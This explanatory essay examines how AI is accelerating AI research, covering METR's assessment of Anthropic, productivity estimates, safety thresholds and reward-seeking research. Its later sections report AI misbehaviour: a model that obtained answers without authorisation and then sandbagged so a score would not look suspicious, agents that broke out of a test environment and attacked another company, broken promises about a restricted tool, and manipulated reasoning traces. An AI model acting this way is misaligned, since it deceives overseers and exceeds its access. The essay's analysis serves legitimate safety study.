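There is good reason to discount such estimates, because people can be very wrong about their own speed. In an earlier trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is little evidence of how current models affect speed. METR (2026) considered a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic's report had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

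METR started a new trial of AI's effect on developer productivity in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) no longer trust its data, as they explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stay are probably those who gain least from it, so the trial understates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it is hard to time a task when the developer is running several agents at once. All of these problems would probably be worse inside an AI laboratory.

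Anthropic separately estimated in September that Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the result depends on what those models classified as leading. The share of work Claude leads is still more relevant than the share of code it writes, because Anthropic's earlier experiments found Claude weaker at choosing the next step, at least when the researcher was already on a good track.

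### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold rise in code would mean for researchers' total output. In the simplest version of this analysis, the value $V$ of a researcher's work depends on code $C$ and everything else $N$, such as reading, planning and interpreting results:

$$V = C^{a} N^{1-a}$$

Here $a$ is the share of a researcher's time spent coding before AI. If $a$ is 0.5 and AI helps only with code, then producing eight times as much code makes the researcher $8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$ times as productive.

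The estimated gain depends little on how easily code can replace other work. If the two are hard to substitute, researchers who code faster will shift the time they save to the rest of the job, so code per hour must have risen by much more than eightfold to produce the observed total. If they are easy to substitute, researchers will spend more time coding, so code per hour must have risen by less. The gain is about 2.7x with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 (hard to substitute) and about 2.9x with an elasticity of 2 (easy to substitute).

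The estimate's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as long for the same work, the real increase is about 4.4x and the researcher's gain falls to 2.1x. Some of the extra code also does things that had too little value for anyone to code by hand. Nate Rush, also at METR, suggested that code might be 1.5 times as long for the same work, and that about half of what remains after adjusting for length might have very little value. That would leave a real increase of about 2.7x and a gain of 1.6x.

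Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree. Anthropic could narrow the range by having people judge a sample of old and new code for length and usefulness.

The later figure of 45x makes the problem more obvious. The same formula gives a gain of 6.7x, so researchers would have become 2.4 times as productive from one quarter to the next. That's hard to believe. It seems more likely that the value of an extra line of code is falling quickly, or that code was counted differently for the two figures.

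Faster researchers speed up a laboratory's overall progress by a smaller factor, because experiments also need chips. If labour has a weight of 55% in research progress and computing power has the rest, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast raise the pace of progress by a factor of $2.8^{0.55}$, or about 1.8. This may explain why Anthropic reported eight times as much code but said in April that AI's effect on its overall progress was well short of a doubling.

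### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured output directly, with access that no outside group seems to have had before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, including results for unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

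The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index exists because a single benchmark stops being informative at both ends. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out, a bad model and an extremely bad model both score 0%. Their solution gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, and fits them so that the expected score is

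$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of capability raises the score to 73%. A model three units above the difficulty scores 95%, and another unit adds only three points. The index combines easy and hard benchmarks, so it can put models from several years on one scale.

METR found that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

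The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes the method is correct. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Any claim of "twice as fast" also has a more basic problem. Benchmarks show fairly well which of two models is better, but not how many times better. An index needs a scale, and a different scale could make the recent gains look larger or smaller. The benchmarks Anthropic uses are also increasingly saturated, as METR notes, so the latest scores depend on small differences near the top of most tests and on a few hard tests.

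Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7x in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9x. He also argues that these models rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, which is how someone could interpret the public models alone.

### How much of it is due to AI

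Progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Coding agents barely existed then, and the new way of training models probably explains much of the change. METR's comparison period begins a month earlier, so the recent speed-up is in addition to the one in 2024, but another change in training methods could have caused it.

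METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the first part, in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7 under the central estimate $(1 + 0.8 \times 0.9)$ and by about 1.3 under the estimate that includes all developers.

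The 80% is a judgement that outsiders can't check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of research output, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that this material could help other developers go faster, which is plausible and may even be a sign that it shows something useful. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

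Other details affect how much to trust the result. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access if it criticises redactions. These disclosures make the report more credible, but the public still has to rely on METR's word for claims that it could normally check against data.

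One episode suggests that outside access changes what people learn. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was literally accurate, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference mattered because a doubling is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and METR considers it plausible that the company had already crossed it (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

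### What a doubling would require of researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out in steps why, if AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material.

Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. If algorithms provided a share $a$ of earlier progress and compute keeps growing as before, then doubling the total requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

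$$\frac{1 + a}{a}$$

This is 3 if algorithms provided half of the progress and 2.5 if they provided two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much AI contributed to it.

Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times faster requires labour to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's estimate for today is roughly 10x, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. Cotra also notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

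The two numbers agree surprisingly well, but both are uncertain. The 12x comes from the kind of self-report that has misled people before, and the square comes from assuming that labour can replace computing power fairly easily. With the less favourable value from American manufacturing (a $\rho$ of −0.4 with equal weights, in Forethought's formula), labour would have to speed up 11-fold to improve algorithms 2.5 times as fast, and 22-fold to improve them 3 times as fast.

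Amdahl's law gives another reason for doubt. A tenfold speed-up means AI has removed at least 90% of the time research used to take. Yet METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully autonomously, although researchers described "signs of life". Both could be true if people now spend a few minutes directing work that once took them days. Otherwise, the true acceleration is probably below two, or causes other than AI explain more of it than METR thinks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the result significant despite its limits, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

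### Tests that models outgrow

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The time horizon of frontier models has recently doubled about every four months. But METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what the existing tasks could measure.

Longer tasks take more skilled labor to calibrate. Timing three experts on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours of work, and at the current rate models might outgrow a new set of tasks within months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's November 20 update, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*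 (2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Estimating a task's duration is easier than measuring it, but any error in the estimate carries over into the time horizon.

The models did much worse on the update's more open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new evaluations for AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These are only two tasks, and philosophy is quite different from machine learning. But designing good evaluations is ordinary work at an AI laboratory, and a system would need to do it to set its own targets.

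This limits what one can conclude from AECI. METR's estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure and reinforcement learning works best. A laboratory's models could improve twice as fast on such tasks but much more slowly at the judgement its researchers still supply. In that case, the index would overstate how soon AI could take over the rest of the research.

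### Why Google DeepMind's account differs

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the production code, but the company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

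Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, seemed to say something else in an interview that The News International covered on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. But he used the term loosely, to mean AI that helps to build its successors, which would include any coding assistant.

The two statements could both be true. Improvements get harder to find, so a steady pace takes more and more effort. Suppose a laboratory needs 50% more research effort each year to keep its pace, but its staff and experiments together provide only 20% more. AI then has to make that effort 25% more productive each year. The index would rise steadily rather than accelerate, even though progress would have slowed without AI. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview, and a chief executive has an obvious interest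 in describing a product as a cause of success.

The difference from Anthropic could be real, since Anthropic may have better research agents or rely on them more. METR examined no other company in this assessment. The figure of 1.4x with all developers included would fit a smaller speed-up elsewhere, though METR explains it differently. The code figures are compatible. Anthropic's 90% is the share of code that Claude wrote, while Google's 88% is the share of changes that needed a person's help, and a change can be written by AI and still need that help.

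Some of the disagreement probably arises because each company builds its own index from benchmarks it chose and compares the results with its own past. A laboratory that accelerated early would have a higher baseline and show a smaller speed-up later. Google's explanation for Argon also shows that the comparison has to include computing power, because otherwise a larger training run looks like better research. Outsiders could compare the two accounts much more easily if both companies published scores on the same index for every major model, including internal ones, along with each model's training compute and the number of researchers who worked on it.

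## Deciding whether the loop is safe to run

The pace of AI research matters for safety because it takes time to test a model, secure it and understand why it behaves as it does. People who worry that automated research could end in catastrophe, such as humans permanently losing control of AI systems, describe several ways this could happen. Each requires a series of things to go wrong, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

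### Progress that outruns testing

In the simplest route to harm, AI speeds up research and new models gain dangerous abilities sooner, but the tests and safeguards for those abilities take as long to develop as before. A developer then puts a model to work, perhaps only inside the company, without knowing what it can do. If a safety team needs six months to build a set of tests, the tests will be six months out of date when they are ready. If progress doubles in speed, those six months will contain what used to be a year's progress.

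There is good evidence for the early steps of the loop. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's 186-page document, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic also says that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes, which saves time but means that Claude is checking code that Claude mostly wrote. A retrospective analysis found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

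Monitoring is also getting harder. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its written reasoning, and that models can now finish some multi-step tasks without writing down any reasoning.

Even so, a developer can wait until testing catches up. The weakest assumption in this argument is that the developer won't wait. Competition makes that assumption plausible, which is why some companies have tried to commit in advance to waiting.

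### Thresholds for accelerated research

A safety threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has promised to take stronger precautions or provide more evidence of safety. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies if the company observes that AI has doubled the pace of progress or expects that it will.

Anthropic's assessments changed quickly during 2026. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. In August, Anthropic still put the speed-up below a factor of two, though METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold in July. On November 10, five days after METR published its estimate of a rough doubling, Anthropic said in an amended securities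 filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

Counting expectations makes sense because METR's range for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3, and a company that waited for clear evidence of a doubling could be well past it before it was sure. But a threshold based on expectations leaves the date largely to the company's judgement. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic learned between August and November and how much it reinterpreted what it already knew.

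### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

Catastrophe could also happen even if progress stayed slow. A model might have a flaw in its aims, such as prioritizing passing a check over doing the work. If it helps build its successor by writing training data, environments and graders, the flaw could affect some of that work and the successor could acquire it. If people don't notice, the flaw could become stronger in later generations.

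Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also describes the opposite outcome, in which well-aligned models find solutions that people have missed, or are wise enough to halt development if they find none.

The outcome depends on whether each generation has more of the flaw than the last. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 actions. After ten generations, the rate exceeds 5% if each generation makes misbehavior 1.5 times as common, but falls to about 1 in 10,000 if each makes it 0.8 times as common.

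Nobody seems to have measured this factor across generations, so inheritance is the weakest link. A new model doesn't simply receive its predecessor's aims, because developers train it on new data and test it. Researchers have had more success in predicting how a behaviour spreads within one training run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics. If a model behaves in some way with probability $p$, the log-odds of the behaviour are

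$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The change in $L$ during reinforcement learning depends on how many standard deviations the behaviour's reward is above or below the reward for the alternatives. The equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using only measurements from the start of training and a constant fitted on one run.

Log-odds also show why an early check can mislead. If $L$ rises by 1 every 100 training steps, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% reaches only 2% after 300 steps, but 52% after 700. A developer who checked only the first few hundred steps might see nothing alarming.

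### What environments teach besides research

An agent rewarded for high scores in a research environment may learn to run better experiments, but it may also learn to work out what the grader rewards. Reward hacking on a particular task can come from a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests. In reward-seeking, which is more general, the model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for a high score and a model that aims to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

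Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the same model on made-up documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set of documents, the grader rewards some feature $f$, for example a compact way of writing loops in code, while users want the opposite. The other set reverses the preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

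$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model's output has the feature after the model learns that the grader $G$ wants it and the other party $D$ doesn't. The second is how often the output has it after the model learns the reverse. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other party's. With only one copy, a model might start using compact loops just because the documents kept mentioning them. Stating the preference in a prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model might recognise it as a test.

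Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a run that used reinforcement learning to make OpenAI's o3 more capable, without safety training. The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 coding evaluations trended upward, more strongly on some evaluations than on others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. Training therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular rather than more obedient in general.

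They also tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often before it read any of the documents, so the larger change was that it became honest once it believed honesty would be rewarded. This suggests that rewarding honesty works, but honesty of this kind could disappear when the model concludes that nobody is grading it.

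Someone reading only the model's reasoning would have missed some of this behaviour. On evaluations aimed at reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

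The method passed some sensible checks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, describes three models trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each model's largest gap favoured the party it had learned to please. The grader gap was also 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to reward-hack, compared with 33 in the ordinary version.

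The main result still comes from one training run of an older model, and released models get safety training that these checkpoints lacked. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied than o3's, but the result is still a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

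### The problem with varied environments

When a model learns the wrong lesson, developers usually train it on more varied situations. In a well-known example, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin around during training would correct this. Højmark and colleagues point out that varying the training may not correct reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full reward wherever the coin is.

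More varied training might even strengthen the tendency to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

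Suppose a run has 100,000 training attempts, split evenly across its environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced in 10,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, but in only 100 if there are 1,000. Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards, can help in all 100,000 attempts in either case, so variety gives it an advantage over these narrower tricks. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, similarly concludes from a simple mathematical model that enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. On a log-log plot of initial rarity against variety, the boundary between runs where it comes to dominate and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. If the slope were 1, for example, a tendency that started out ten times rarer would need ten times as much variety to take over.

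The usual way to stop a research agent from learning the quirks of a few environments is to generate thousands more. If the prediction is right, an agent trained on the larger collection learns fewer quirks but gets better at guessing what any grader will reward.

However, the argument applies to every strategy that works in many environments, including understanding the task and doing it properly. If honest work and reward-seeking always earned the same reward, variety would favour neither. Reward-seeking earns more wherever a grader has a flaw that the model can find, and automatically built environments have many such flaws. Better graders therefore reduce but don't remove the pressure towards reward-seeking, since a reward-seeking model that finds no flaws will still do well.

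A developer could keep the variety, remove any environment where agents find a hack, and measure the grader gap at several points during training. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking both during and after training. A developer could also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to defy instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects elsewhere.

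### Agents that act outside their environments

A research agent needs to run code, launch training jobs and use expensive chips, so its environment gives it more access than most software has. An agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it and reach systems it was not supposed to touch. It might damage those systems or gain access it could use later. This could become a catastrophe only if people were also unable to detect or stop the agent.

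Kahn reports that a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service that gave agents isolated spaces to run code during training. It restored the service with significant additional restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Other research continued under stronger controls.

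The weakest step in the argument is the one from a breach to a lasting loss of control. OpenAI discovered what had happened and could still turn the service off. In Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research doubts that recent incidents come from models with coherent long-term plans. Schoen thinks current models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval, but says a model with a real long-term goal could look exactly the same from the outside.

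Models might also cause a catastrophe without such a plan. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations could eventually lead to people losing power to AI systems, though it describes its analysis as speculative. This could happen, for example, if agents do more and more of the checking and their reports look good whether or not the work is good.

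### What happened to the computing power

OpenAI's records from the following weeks show how its use of computing power changed after it restricted a model. On August 7, the company confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the next week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

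These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers finding other uses for the chips. The 85% refers to this later restriction, not to the two-week pause in July, when reinforcement learning declined sharply.

The restriction may still have made OpenAI safer, because it applied to the model the company was most worried about. It probably did much less to slow research, since experiments on other models can produce algorithms that a laboratory later uses on its best one. A slowdown meant to give safety work more time would have to cover how the spare computing power is used. OpenAI similarly says that discussions about the pace of AI should include how best to use computing power affected by new controls.

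### Whether automated researchers can solve the problem

OpenAI's main safety argument for continuing is that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI also argues that capable, aligned systems could protect critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents. It acknowledges that it can't assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities.

This plan can work only if AI speeds up alignment research at least as much as it speeds up everything else. If capabilities research became twice as fast and alignment research only 1.3 times as fast, alignment would fall further behind. There is some reason to expect this, because agents learn best from tasks with a reliable score. The alignment problem on which Anthropic's agents did so well was unusual in having a clear measure of success, whereas no script can determine whether a model will stay honest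 in a situation that nobody has tested.

Reward-seeking makes it harder to decide whether the loop is safe to run. When a grader is imperfect, a reward-seeking model aims for what looks correct to the grader, so an automated alignment researcher with this tendency might produce arguments that persuade reviewers even if they are wrong. OpenAI would need the automated researcher to be fairly trustworthy already before relying on it to make models trustworthy.

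Much useful safety work has a measurable result. An agent can search a training environment for security flaws, or test how often a monitor catches deliberately planted misbehaviour. Automating this kind of work first would reduce the risk from agents that escape their environments, even if people still had to answer the deeper questions about a model's aims.

### Slowing down

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants development to depend on confidence in safety. In remarks that Kahn quotes, he says "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. He also wants companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory, and wants outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them.

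Yet Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences. Kahn calls this circular because it answers dangerous AI with more powerful AI. The argument isn't necessarily circular if someone else will build dangerous systems anyway, but it does depend on whether defenders need much smarter models. If the models they already have could do most of the defensive work, a company could slow its next training run and use the computing power for defence.

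Anthropic says it would expect to join a verified pause, but such a pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. An agreement would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. Arms-control agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty show that verification is possible, but the necessary systems and trust took decades to build.

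If an agreement stopped only the largest training runs, laboratories could move their chips to smaller experiments and resume the large runs later with better methods. Inspectors would therefore have to know what laboratories were using the chips for, not just whether a very large run was under way.

Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

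The effect on the overall pace may be very small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from a model, so the exact number means little, but a six-week delay to one run plausibly sets progress back by far less than six weeks. Researchers can keep improving their methods during the wait, and other companies don't have to wait at all.

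The 14-day rule would probably slow research only slightly, for the same reason. If a new model makes research 10% faster than the old one, using the old model for another two weeks sets progress back by a little over a day. The rule is still worth trying because it adds a pause before a new model starts helping to build its successor. How much the pause helps depends on whether two weeks of testing can reveal a problem serious enough to make the company wait longer.

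### Making the loop visible to outsiders

Voluntary disclosures have taught the public a lot about automated research. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August document, points out that Anthropic revealed much that it did not have to, though the commentary's favourable verdict depends on the company not having left out the worst. OpenAI believes that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Such a requirement would let people compare companies if it also set common measures.

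None of the three major proposals to regulate frontier AI before the US Congress had become law as of early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A rule about release alone comes too late for this loop, because a laboratory can spend months using an unreleased model to build its successor. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would address the loop more directly by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and if progress really has doubled in speed, laboratories would make as much progress in that time as they used to make in three years.
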